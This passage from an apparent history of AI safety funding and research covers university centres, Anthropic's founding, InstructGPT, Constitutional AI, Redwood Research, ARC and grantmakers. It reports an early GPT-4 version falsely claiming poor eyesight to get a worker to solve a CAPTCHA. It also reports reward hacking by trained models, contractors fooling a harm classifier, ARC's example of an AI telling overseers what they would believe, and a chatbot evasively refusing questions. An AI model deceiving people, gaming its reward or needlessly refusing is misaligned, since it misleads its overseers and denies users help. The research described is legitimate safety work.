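CSET said around that time that it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports, or almost one a week since its launch. The reports covered subjects such as the supply of advanced computer chips, China's AI research and the immigration of skilled workers. In 2023, a CSET paper led Sam Altman to complain about Helen Toner.

The number of reports is weak evidence of whether officials used them. Open Philanthropy's other aim was to prepare people for policy jobs, and there is better evidence of success there. Ben Buchanan, a founding fellow, became a special adviser on AI at the White House. Matheny's move is weaker evidence, since he had been a senior official before he came to Georgetown.

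### Centres, professors and students

Most academic safety research took place in groups much smaller than Russell's. A centre has several professors and its own staff, so it can continue if any one of them leaves. A single professor's group, usually made up of that professor's students and postdocs, costs less and can start quickly, but it may end when the professor takes another job.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was first author of the off-switch paper as a doctoral student at Berkeley, became a professor at MIT in 2021 and started the Algorithmic Alignment Group. He continued to study how machines can learn what people want, and he trained doctoral students of his own, which was the sort of result Open Philanthropy had hoped for when it funded Berkeley.

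At New York University, Sam Bowman, known for his research on language models, started the Alignment Research Group in 2022 with support from donors including Open Philanthropy and Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The group tested whether people could supervise models that knew more than they did, including by having models debate each other. Bowman, on whom the group depended, soon moved to Anthropic.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began at Cambridge in 2012, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its founding executive director. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. Both covered far more than technical safety. David Krueger, who had helped write DeepMind's 2018 proposal for recursive reward modelling, set up a machine learning group in Cambridge's engineering department in 2021. Open Philanthropy supported his research,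 which included attempts to define reward hacking precisely. He left for the University of Montreal in 2024, while the two centres continued.

Stanford's Center for AI Safety dates from the late 2010s. Clark Barrett, Mykel Kochenderfer and other professors there work mainly on mathematical methods for verifying that aircraft, cars and other automated systems behave as they should. Companies help fund the center. A separate Stanford initiative on existential risk, started in 2020, hosted the student project that became MATS.

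Open Philanthropy also paid some doctoral students directly. Its AI Fellowship, which chose its first seven students in 2018 and its last group in 2022, covered tuition and living costs at whichever university the student attended. This let it support good students in departments without a safety group. The drawback was that fellows could use their training for any kind of work. Noam Brown, one of the first seven, had built poker programs that beat top professionals, and he later helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models. Whether his fellowship succeeded depends on whether the aim was to support excellent AI researchers or to make AI safer.

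Other funders now run similar schemes. The Cooperative AI Foundation offers the highest-ranked applicants to its PhD fellowship up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*).

By 2024 Open Philanthropy was also funding specific research projects at universities. Good Ventures lists five such grants between July and October of that year, worth about $4.5 million in total. Four were for benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do, in areas such as cyberattacks and AI research. The University of Maryland received the largest, $1,721,079. Such grants can produce a useful test within a year or two, but they give a professor less freedom than Russell had to develop an idea for its own sake.

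### The National Science Foundation joins in

Professors who had never met anyone at Open Philanthropy were more familiar with NSF grants as a way to pay for research. In February 2023, after what *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* described as a year of negotiation, the NSF announced a joint programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures that planned to spend $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and the government about $15 million.

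NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for larger ones. The smaller awards could pay about $267,000 a year, more than four times the average in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round. Applicants had to define exactly what they meant by safety, state the conditions under which it would hold, and test their claims with simulations, prototypes or real systems.

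The programme's rules excluded projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of making a system more accurate. This sensibly guarded against relabelling existing work as safety research, which had worried Open Philanthropy after the 2015 grant round. The rules also excluded work on defending systems against attackers, which many people in the field would count as safety work.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had helped to define the subject, but they had little control over the choice of winners. NSF ran the reviews with ordinary academic reviewers and made the decisions. The donors could watch the process and read the reviews without the reviewers' names, and they would receive the winners' annual and final reports. Their employees could not take part in any proposal.

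The first awards, made later in 2023, totalled $10.9 million across 11 projects, according to NSF. Most concerned robots, self-driving cars, power grids or other systems that control physical machinery. Researchers at Virginia, for example, planned to test driving software in rare but realistic situations that might make it fail. Only two projects were clearly about generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois.

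Open Philanthropy probably would not have chosen this mix by itself, given its concern with transformative AI. Methods for keeping a power grid stable may not help much with a model that can deceive its testers. Still, the $5 million seems reasonably spent, because the programme brought in engineers with long experience of proving dangerous machines safe and gave AI safety the approval of the US government's main funder of basic computer science.

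### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute even though it had money and well-known researchers. Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 as a three-year project within the university's Faculty of Philosophy. According to Anders Sandberg, who worked there from its early years, Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together, the grants were about three and a half times the roughly £4.2 million it had received from its main funding sources from 2005 to 2016. The institute had around 40 staff at its peak.

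Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the second grant was then the largest donation in the Faculty's history, but that much of it went unspent. The Faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 it stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. The AI governance group, by then the institute's largest team, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

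Sandberg blames gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. He reports that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. He also admits that the institute put too little effort into its relations with the Faculty and several times badly misjudged how its messages would come across.

This is one side's account, and Oxford has said little in reply. The university's statement called the closure a difficult decision and praised the institute's contribution. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* dismissed it as a "non-statement". Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* also concluded that the Faculty's decisions appeared to be the cause. Nobody outside the university can tell how much of the dispute was about administration and how much was about the institute's work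 or conduct.

The institute's own hiring policy made it easier to close. It gave researchers two- or three-year contracts so that it could take chances on unusual people, and it extended only about 30% of those contracts. Once the Faculty stopped renewals, the staff would leave as their contracts ended, without anyone having to dismiss them. At Berkeley, by contrast, Russell and his partners were already established professors, and their students were earning degrees there.

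A donor to a university unit should therefore ask who controls appointments, because a grant doesn't give the unit permission to hire. A larger grant may even add to the strain if the department's administration stays the same size. Georgetown's centre grew just as fast on far more money, and the Cambridge centres, which shared many of the Oxford institute's interests, survived, so one closure is not a good reason to avoid universities altogether.

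The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) exists partly to get around university bureaucracy. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Russell's centre, founded the nonprofit in 2017 to hire people and buy things for university groups faster than the universities can. According to CHAI, Russell's assistant worked at the Berkeley centre but was on BERI's payroll. In September 2024 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $30,000 for the Algorithmic Alignment Group. BERI's help could not have saved the Oxford institute, because only the university could renew its contracts.

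By 2024 the field also depended much less on any one institute than when Open Philanthropy first looked at AI risk. The Future of Humanity Institute noted in its closing statement that leading AI labs, government agencies and specialised research centres now worked on subjects that had once been hard to establish in a single philosophy department.

### The centres in 2026

Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to Russell's centre covered five years and ended around the start of 2026. The centre remained active, and invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, held on the Californian coast on 4–7 June. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) lists poster topics that include Russell's original programme of assistance games and provably beneficial AI, along with safeguards for language models, interpretability and governance.

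The main grants to Georgetown's centre ran until 2025. Toner, who had helped found the centre and stayed on after losing her seat on OpenAI's board, became its interim executive director that year.

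## Anthropic's founding and the growth of lab safety teams, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts during training. Earlier models of its kind had at most a tenth as many. Until then, developers had usually retrained a language model on thousands of examples for each new task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could often do a new task without retraining, given a short instruction and a few examples in its input.

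### Why safety researchers turned to language models

GPT-3 could translate an English word into French when the prompt included several example translations. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of the model, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that larger versions generally gained more from such examples. On a trivia test, the full model answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several, a record for a model that could not look anything up. It still did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

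Some abilities appeared abruptly as language models grew. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei gave the example of adding two three-digit numbers. A model with 5 billion parameters always got the sum wrong, while one with 100 billion got it right 70 or 80% of the time. The models' average error in predicting the next word fell smoothly with size, so a researcher who watched only that average would have had no warning of the jump.

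This made language models useful for studying problems that safety researchers had mostly explored in thought experiments or toy environments. A robot in a gridworld has four possible moves, but people can ask a language model for anything, and its designers can't list every possible reply. Training also gives the model the wrong objective. GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, whereas its users wanted it to follow their instructions truthfully and without causing harm.

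Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, gave another reason to study large models. A small model that lacks an answer may contradict itself when someone repeats the question, but a larger one can give a false answer that takes much more questioning to expose.

Dario Amodei later claimed that his group built GPT-2 and GPT-3 for safety research, because learning from human feedback did not work on models as small as GPT-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*. That may well have been one motive, since the group had helped develop the feedback method in 2017. But its members also believed earlier than most that models would keep improving with more computing power, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 soon after announcing it.

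One objection to this kind of safety research is that it needs ever larger models, and building them may hasten the danger. Dario Amodei answered that a safety group should work on models reasonably close to the state of the art and set an example for other labs. He also hoped that universities would contribute methods that didn't require large models. Daniela Amodei thought training large models had become almost prohibitively expensive for academics. A graduate student could run gridworld experiments on ordinary equipment, but only a few companies could train a model like GPT-3, so much of the new research had to take place inside the labs or with their permission.

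### Who left OpenAI, and why

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were leaving to start a new project. Seven people moved together in early 2021, and more followed. By June, the new company, Anthropic, had Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least nine other former OpenAI employees, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Daniela Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks, and Jack Clark, who had worked on policy, also joined.

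OpenAI lost some of its leading model builders as well as safety researchers. At least seven of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, including the first two listed, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, were at Anthropic by the end of 2022. Paul Christiano also left OpenAI in the winter of 2020–21, but he started a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, instead of joining Anthropic.

In the first public explanation, OpenAI wrote that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research, and Sam Altman said he looked forward to collaborating with it for years to come. In March 2022 the Amodeis told the Future of Life Institute that they had wanted to make a "focused research bet" on combining larger models with safety. They had already been making this bet inside OpenAI, but wanted an organisation whose every strategic decision served it. Dario Amodei gave much the same reason in Fortune's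 *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

His later accounts were much harsher. In 2025, according to The Decoder, he said he had left because he no longer trusted the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, who kept the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases to themselves. Business Today (2026) reported that he told Bloomberg in June 2026 there was no point arguing with people whose vision you don't share and whom you don't trust. A press report quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, attributed the split to disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

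These explanations can all be true. People who distrust their managers have a good reason to want their own organisation, and in 2021 both sides had reasons to be polite. Amodei had something to gain from the harsher version, which he gave while running OpenAI's main competitor and after OpenAI's board had fired Altman partly over his honesty. No document from 2020 shows which decisions the people who left objected to. Their wish to make such decisions themselves has been a consistent part of the story since 2022.

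### Anthropic's first $124 million

Anthropic announced its first large investment round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who also funded safety nonprofits, led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, technology entrepreneur James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic planned to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power, and aimed to make large models more reliable, easier to interpret and more responsive to human feedback.

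Two of the largest donors to AI safety were therefore among the first investors in a company that would build frontier models. The round was about four times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Unlike that grant, Moskovitz's investment could make a profit. Cari Tuna told Forbes India that Moskovitz invested before it was obvious that AI labs would make money. He moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025.

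Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated social purpose against profit. It said in 2021 that it would concentrate on research "in the immediate term", but by 2023 it was selling its own chatbot, Claude, to businesses. OpenAI's description of the project may have been accurate in 2020, but a preference for research over products can't have been the lasting difference between the two companies.

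### Rebuilding and counting the teams

OpenAI responded to the departures by tying safety work more closely to its products. Mira Murati took charge of research, products and partnerships, and Altman said that making AI safer was a company-wide priority and a key part of her job. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021 to lead its alignment work. He had helped develop the 2017 method for learning from human comparisons, and at OpenAI he could test it on a commercial language model and its customers' requests.

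DeepMind had two main groups working on technical safety by 2022. Rohin Shah led the Alignment team. Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed safety through debate while he was at OpenAI, led the Scalable Alignment team, which studied how people could supervise increasingly capable systems. Irving also worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that learned from people's judgements of whether it had broken written rules.

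Nobody outside the labs can say how many safety researchers they employed in these years. Anthropic reported around 40 staff in total when it announced its second investment round in April 2022. Those staff can't be divided neatly into safety researchers and everyone else. Daniela Amodei described work on more capable models as a central pillar, with safety research winding around it like a helix, so an engineer who trained the models might reasonably be counted in either group.

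The best clue to the size of OpenAI's alignment team is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The paper describes InstructGPT as a joint project of the alignment team, led by Leike and Ryan Lowe. It lists 20 authors and marks nine of them as primary, including Christiano, who had already left. That suggests a core group of very roughly eight in March 2022. DeepMind's author lists are no better as a guide to team size, because it employed many more people on other kinds of research. It is therefore impossible to tell how long OpenAI took to replace the people it lost, or which of the three labs had the largest safety team.

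### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after testing how well they could recognise harmful text and how often they agreed with the researchers. Most of the requests in the project came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. Customers wanted stories, ideas, summaries and answers to questions, among other things.

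OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by contractors, using about 13,000 requests. This taught the model what a helpful answer looks like, but writing answers is slow.

In the second step, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model learned to predict which answer in each pair the contractors preferred, using the same formula that OpenAI and DeepMind had used for clips of simulated robots in 2017. It gave higher scores to answers that people would probably prefer.

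The third step was reinforcement learning. The model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored its answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process would find answers that the reward model overrates, just as the Pong agent of 2017 learned to play endless rallies. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty when the new model moved too far from the one that had learned from demonstrations:

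score = reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

The probabilities are those the new and old models give the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reward model gives a strange, flattering answer a reward of 3. If the new model is 20 times as likely as the old one to produce it, the penalty is about 1.5 (0.5 × ln 20), leaving a final score of about 1.5. A plainer answer that has a reward of 2 and is equally likely under both models gets no penalty, so it scores 2 and training favours it.

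### A small model beats a large one

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers added examples of good answers to GPT-3's input.

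Most of the contractors who judged the answers had also supplied training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their tastes. OpenAI therefore hired a separate group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often. The customers' requests might also have favoured InstructGPT because they were written for earlier versions of it, but the results were similar on requests written for GPT-3.

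The main training runs for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3. For the customers' tasks, teaching a model what people wanted was therefore a far better use of money than making it bigger. This training did not make the small model more knowledgeable than the large one. On a test of common falsehoods, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size, though the larger versions of InstructGPT improved.

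Other safety results were mixed. On tasks where an answer should use only the information in the request, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but did no better without that instruction and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

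Ouyang and colleagues considered this obedience perhaps the model's greatest limitation. During training, they had told contractors to put helpfulness first, even when a request could lead to harm. They also described whose preferences the model had learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. InstructGPT was good evidence that a company could align a model with a particular group of people, but who that group should be remained an open question.

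The researchers acknowledged that they were not directly studying how to control an AI more capable than people. They argued that testing a method on real customers quickly shows what works, while theories about future systems provide no such feedback. This is a strong argument for starting with current models, but a weaker reason to expect the same method to keep working once people can no longer judge the answers.

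### Constitutional AI

To reduce the need for human judges, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgements about harm with short written principles, called a constitution, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Crowdworkers had rewarded Anthropic's earlier chatbot for dodging difficult questions, because replies such as "I can't answer that" are harmless. It is also hard to inspect the goals of a model trained on tens of thousands of human choices.

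The researchers started with a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful, and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. They then asked the model to say what was harmful about its answer, and it replied that breaking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer to remove the harm, the new version advised against breaking in.

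The researchers gave the model about 183,000 harmful requests, most of which another model had written. The model criticised and revised its answer to each request four times, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random. The researchers then trained a new model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage resembled InstructGPT's, except that an AI judged which answer was less harmful. It was given two answers and a principle for choosing between them, such as preferring the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. If it gave the first answer a probability of 80%, a reward model was trained to match that figure. People still made the roughly 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness.

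Crowdworkers then talked to models with up to 52 billion parameters and chose between their answers. They found the constitutional model significantly less harmful than the models trained on human feedback. It almost never evaded questions and was only slightly less helpful.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to human feedback. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that was equally harmless but evasive. The people who trained the older model had no such instruction and probably taught it to be evasive. Human judges given the new instruction might therefore have achieved part of the improvement too.

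The model's self-criticism also mattered less than the method's description suggests. Its criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did nearly as well when they revised their answers without criticizing them first. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores either, although rewording some of them seemed to make the model less preachy. Too much training led to another case of reward hacking, this time of a reward model that had learned from an AI. The model scolded users or added stock reassurances, telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

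A comparison with InstructGPT shows the kind of progress Anthropic was claiming. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it treated the question as serious and offered several theories. Dario Amodei put the same question to a constitutional model in his 2023 interview with Fortune and reported that it recognised the joke. Anthropic chose this example itself, so it proves little, but it illustrates the difference between a model that only refuses or obeys and one that understands what the user is doing.

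More fundamentally, the judge can share the faults of the model it judges. If neither can recognise that a piece of advice is subtly dangerous, a principle against dangerous advice will not remove it. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that supervision by AI works only if the supervisor stays aligned and keeps up with the abilities of the system it supervises. Anthropic was still using Constitutional AI in 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was by then trying to give Claude values rather than rules.

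### Circuits

Amodei wanted safety methods that fail in different ways. If one method catches 90% of a model's harmful answers and a second, unrelated method also catches 90%, only 1% get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If both methods miss the same answers, 10% get through. Human feedback and Constitutional AI both evaluate a model's answers, so they may well miss the same things. Interpretability offered a different kind of check because it examines the computations that produce the answers.

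Olah treated a trained network like a computer program whose source code has been lost, and tried to work out what its parts do. He used the term "circuit" for a group of connected parts that performs a recognisable job. At OpenAI in 2020, he and his colleagues had studied a network that classifies images and found, for instance, a part that detected cars by combining the outputs of parts that detected windows and wheels.

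At Anthropic, Olah's team moved on to language models, starting with tiny ones with only one or two layers. These models contain attention heads, components that use earlier words to help predict the next one. In the two-layer models, the team found pairs of heads that work together to continue a pattern.

Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorvin Plake, and "Zorvin" appears again a page later. The first head has already labelled each word with the word before it, so "Plake" is labelled with "Zorvin". At the second "Zorvin", the other head finds the word with that label, "Plake", and makes it a more likely next word. The team named this second head an induction head. It works for names that weren't in the model's training data, so it can't depend on memorised facts.

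Induction heads offered a possible explanation for GPT-3's surprising ability to learn a task from examples in its input. In 2022 the team reported that these heads form during training at about the same time as models abruptly get better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small models made them much worse at this, which is good evidence that the heads cause the ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared together, which could be due to a common cause.

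Amodei warned against overstating the discovery when he spoke to the Future of Life Institute. Induction heads appear in both small and large models, but they explain only part of what these models do. He compared the research to biology, where a cell looks very complicated until someone finds a principle that recurs everywhere. He acknowledged that such principles might become harder to find as models grew. By 2026 Anthropic's researchers could trace some of the steps its commercial models take to reach an answer, but nobody could explain all of a frontier model's behaviour this way.

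## New nonprofit groups and the collapse of FTX, 2021 to 2023

At the start of 2021, someone who wanted to do technical AI safety research outside a lab or a university had few employers to choose from besides MIRI. Over the next two years, Open Philanthropy and a few other donors paid for new nonprofits that experimented on language models, tested the labs' systems and trained newcomers. One of the donors was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. When it went bankrupt in November 2022, many groups lost money they had expected, and some had to return money they had already received.

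### Open Philanthropy's giving, year by year

The table below counts each grant in full in the year Open Philanthropy awarded it. The totals for 2015 to 2017 and for 2021 come from an independent tally. The 2022 total adds up the grants labelled as AI risk in Open Philanthropy's database, and the 2023 total is an estimate from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The figures for 2018 to 2020 are rough minimums based on the largest known grants.

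| Year | Total | Largest known grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19 million | Future of Life Institute, $1.19 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Berkeley (Russell's centre), $5.56 million |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | OpenAI, $30 million; MIRI, $3.75 million |
| 2018 | $17 million or more | Future of Humanity Institute, £13.3 million (partly for other risks) |
| 2019 | $58 million or more | Georgetown, $55 million; MIRI, $2.65 million |
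| 2020 | $7.7 million or more | MIRI, $7.7 million |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | Georgetown, $46.9 million; Berkeley, $12.0 million; Redwood Research, $9.4 million |
| 2022 | $72 million | Deep learning alignment projects, $14.5 million; MIT, $13.3 million; Redwood Research, $10.7 million |
| 2023 | $46 million | Epoch, $6.9 million; Center for AI Safety, $5.9 million; Redwood Research, $5.3 million |

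A few large grants account for most of the jumps in the yearly totals. Russell's centre received 85% of the 2016 total, and OpenAI received 69% of the 2017 total. In 2021, Georgetown's think tank, Russell's centre and Redwood together received $68.3 million, or 84% of the $81.7 million total. That total probably includes the think tank's grants, since it is hard to reach without them, although the tally is supposed to cover technical safety, which the think tank does not study.

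Multi-year grants also exaggerate the 2021 peak. Georgetown had three years to spend $38.9 million of its money, and Berkeley had five years to spend its grant. If the total included only one year's share of each, it would fall to about $46 million, the same as in 2023. (A full comparison would also spread out the other long grants.)

Open Philanthropy awarded about $42 million for AI from January to June 2022, roughly twice what FTX gave. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* found only $1.8 million in AI grants from Open Philanthropy that year and concluded that FTX was giving more than ten times as much. The commenter's total was too low because the grant database's downloadable file kept only one label per grant, and many AI grants appeared only under "longtermism", the view that protecting the distant future is a priority.

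Even careful estimates of total funding can differ. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. That is less than Georgetown's grant alone, so 80,000 Hours must have spread that grant over several years or left it out. Open Philanthropy has also changed amounts after publishing them, including the Berkeley grant in April 2024, according to Longterm Wiki.

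### Redwood Research

Redwood Research started in Berkeley in 2021 to do experiments that might help make much more capable AI systems safe. In its first large project, it tested whether a language model could learn to avoid one kind of mistake almost completely. The model wrote continuations of short stories, and a second model, called a classifier, was meant to reject any in which somebody got hurt.

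Contractors then tried to fool the classifier. When it let through a passage in which a character was injured, Redwood added the passage to the training data. Training on these passages raised the average time contractors needed to find a new failure from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested which words to change, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

The training helped, but a determined person could still beat the classifier in under an hour. That is not nearly good enough for a system whose mistakes might be catastrophic. Redwood later acknowledged that its first public description of the results had been too positive. It then turned to studying how companies could supervise models they don't fully trust.

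Open Philanthropy's support for Redwood started at $9.4 million in 2021, rose to $10.7 million in 2022 and then fell to $5.3 million. FTX gave $6.6 million in July 2022. Open Philanthropy provided about 79% of the $32 million from these two donors, but a somewhat smaller share of Redwood's total income, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave Redwood money.

Experiments of this kind are expensive. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* used tax returns to calculate that Redwood spent $3.30 in total for every dollar of wages, compared with $1.60 at MIRI, whose researchers mostly did mathematics.

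### The Alignment Research Center and its evaluations team

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after leaving OpenAI. Its first major report, published that December, was about how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer.

ARC's example was an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have detected that the diamond is gone, but the people who trained it judged its reports by looking at the camera. It could therefore have learned to report what a person watching the video would believe, which is that the diamond is safe. During training these reports are usually the same as honest ones, so the trainers can't reliably tell the two apart using ordinary feedback.

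ARC invited proposals for solving this theoretical problem and paid $274,000 in prizes in early 2022. The prizes attracted new people to the problem, but nobody solved it.

ARC also set up an evaluations team under Beth Barnes, who had studied debate at OpenAI. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team tested whether early versions could make money, copy themselves to new computers and avoid being shut down. The early versions could not do these things reliably. In one test the model, with help from a researcher, asked an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight.

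The test gave OpenAI and the public some outside evidence about a dangerous ability before the model went on sale. It was not very strong evidence that the released model was safe, because the team had limited access and did not test the final version. The team separated from ARC in late 2023 and took the name METR.

Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25 million that November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the evaluations team $325,000 in 2023. These grants were small compared with Redwood's, partly because ARC's early work was mostly theory, which needs little computing power.

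### MATS and the Center for AI Safety

MATS, the training programme that began as a student project at Stanford, matches new researchers with experienced mentors. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made four grants for it, totalling about $5.1 million. MATS was not yet an independent organisation, so the money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit called AI Safety Support, and Conjecture, a London start-up that hosted part of the programme.

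In one early project, a team of participants mentored by Alex Turner ran the language model GPT-2 on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded its internal activations for each, and subtracted one set from the other. Adding the difference to the model's activations while it wrote made its text more affectionate, even when the prompt expressed hatred. This showed that researchers could change a model's behaviour without retraining it, though a method that works for tone might not work for something like honesty.

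The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks runs in San Francisco, does technical research and field-building. In November 2022 it received $5,160,000 in general support, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*.

The Center for AI Safety's best-known early achievement was a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most-cited researchers in AI.

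Open Philanthropy later presented the statement as a sign that its early commitment to AI safety had raised awareness of the risks. The grant helped pay for the organisation that collected the signatures, but ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, and Hinton had already left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers. The centre's contribution was to get people who might otherwise have spoken separately to sign the same statement.

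### How the other funders chose

Jaan Tallinn started the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019 and supplies most of its money. The fund usually held two grant rounds a year. By the end of 2023 it had given about $53 million to AI safety, about $30 million of it that year, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Its median AI safety grant was $100,000, compared with about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

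The fund asks several advisers, called recommenders, to estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and software then combines the estimates. The first dollars usually do the most good, so the estimates fall as an applicant gets more money.

Suppose a recommender has $400,000 to divide between two groups. She gives the first dollar to group A a score of 10, and the score for each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $500,000. For group B, the score starts at 6 and falls steadily to zero at $300,000. The best division is $300,000 for A and $100,000 for B, because another dollar would then score 4 at either group and moving money between them can't improve the result.

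Each recommender has a separate share of the budget in the calculation, so one enthusiastic recommender can direct money to a group the others consider mediocre. The recommenders discuss their reasons and revise their estimates, and Tallinn makes the final decision.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, makes much smaller grants. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, enough to support one person for a few months of research or training. A small committee scores applications, and the fund pays for those with a high enough average score.

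Averaging committee members' scores gives one member's enthusiasm a different weight than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method does. If three members score a proposal 5, 1 and 0, its average is 2, and it will lose to a proposal that all three score 3. Averaging therefore tends to protect against one member's mistake, but it may also lead the committee to reject an unusual idea that only one member understands.

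The Long-Term Future Fund was only partly independent of Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 40% of its money in 2022. About half came from direct donations. In 2023 the fund gave out $6.67 million, roughly two-thirds of it for AI safety, and Open Philanthropy contributed $3.1 million.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist who said he had gone into finance to earn money to give away. In February 2022 his company launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million in its first year. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, where he investigated the 2021 grant to Russell's centre.

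The Future Fund made grants in three ways. Its staff found some projects themselves, an open call brought in others, and the fund gave more than 100 regrantors their own budgets. Regrantors could recommend grants to people they knew or had come across in their work. The staff mainly checked these recommendations for legal problems, conflicts of interest and possible harm, rather than repeating the whole evaluation. This let the fund decide quickly and support people its staff might never have heard of, but it also favoured applicants who knew regrantors.

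By the end of June 2022, the Future Fund had made 76 AI grants worth about $20 million, according to a breakdown in the comments on *Historical EA funding data*. The largest, $5 million, went to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant. One of the smallest was $50,000 for one person to do six months of safety research. The same breakdown shows $30 million for preventing pandemics and other biological threats, and $34 million for effective altruism itself.

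*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the Future Fund's AI grants had reached about $32 million by August. That figure counts grants in the fund's public list, some of which the fund may never have paid in full. Even so, the fund had become one of the largest AI safety donors within six months.

### November 2022

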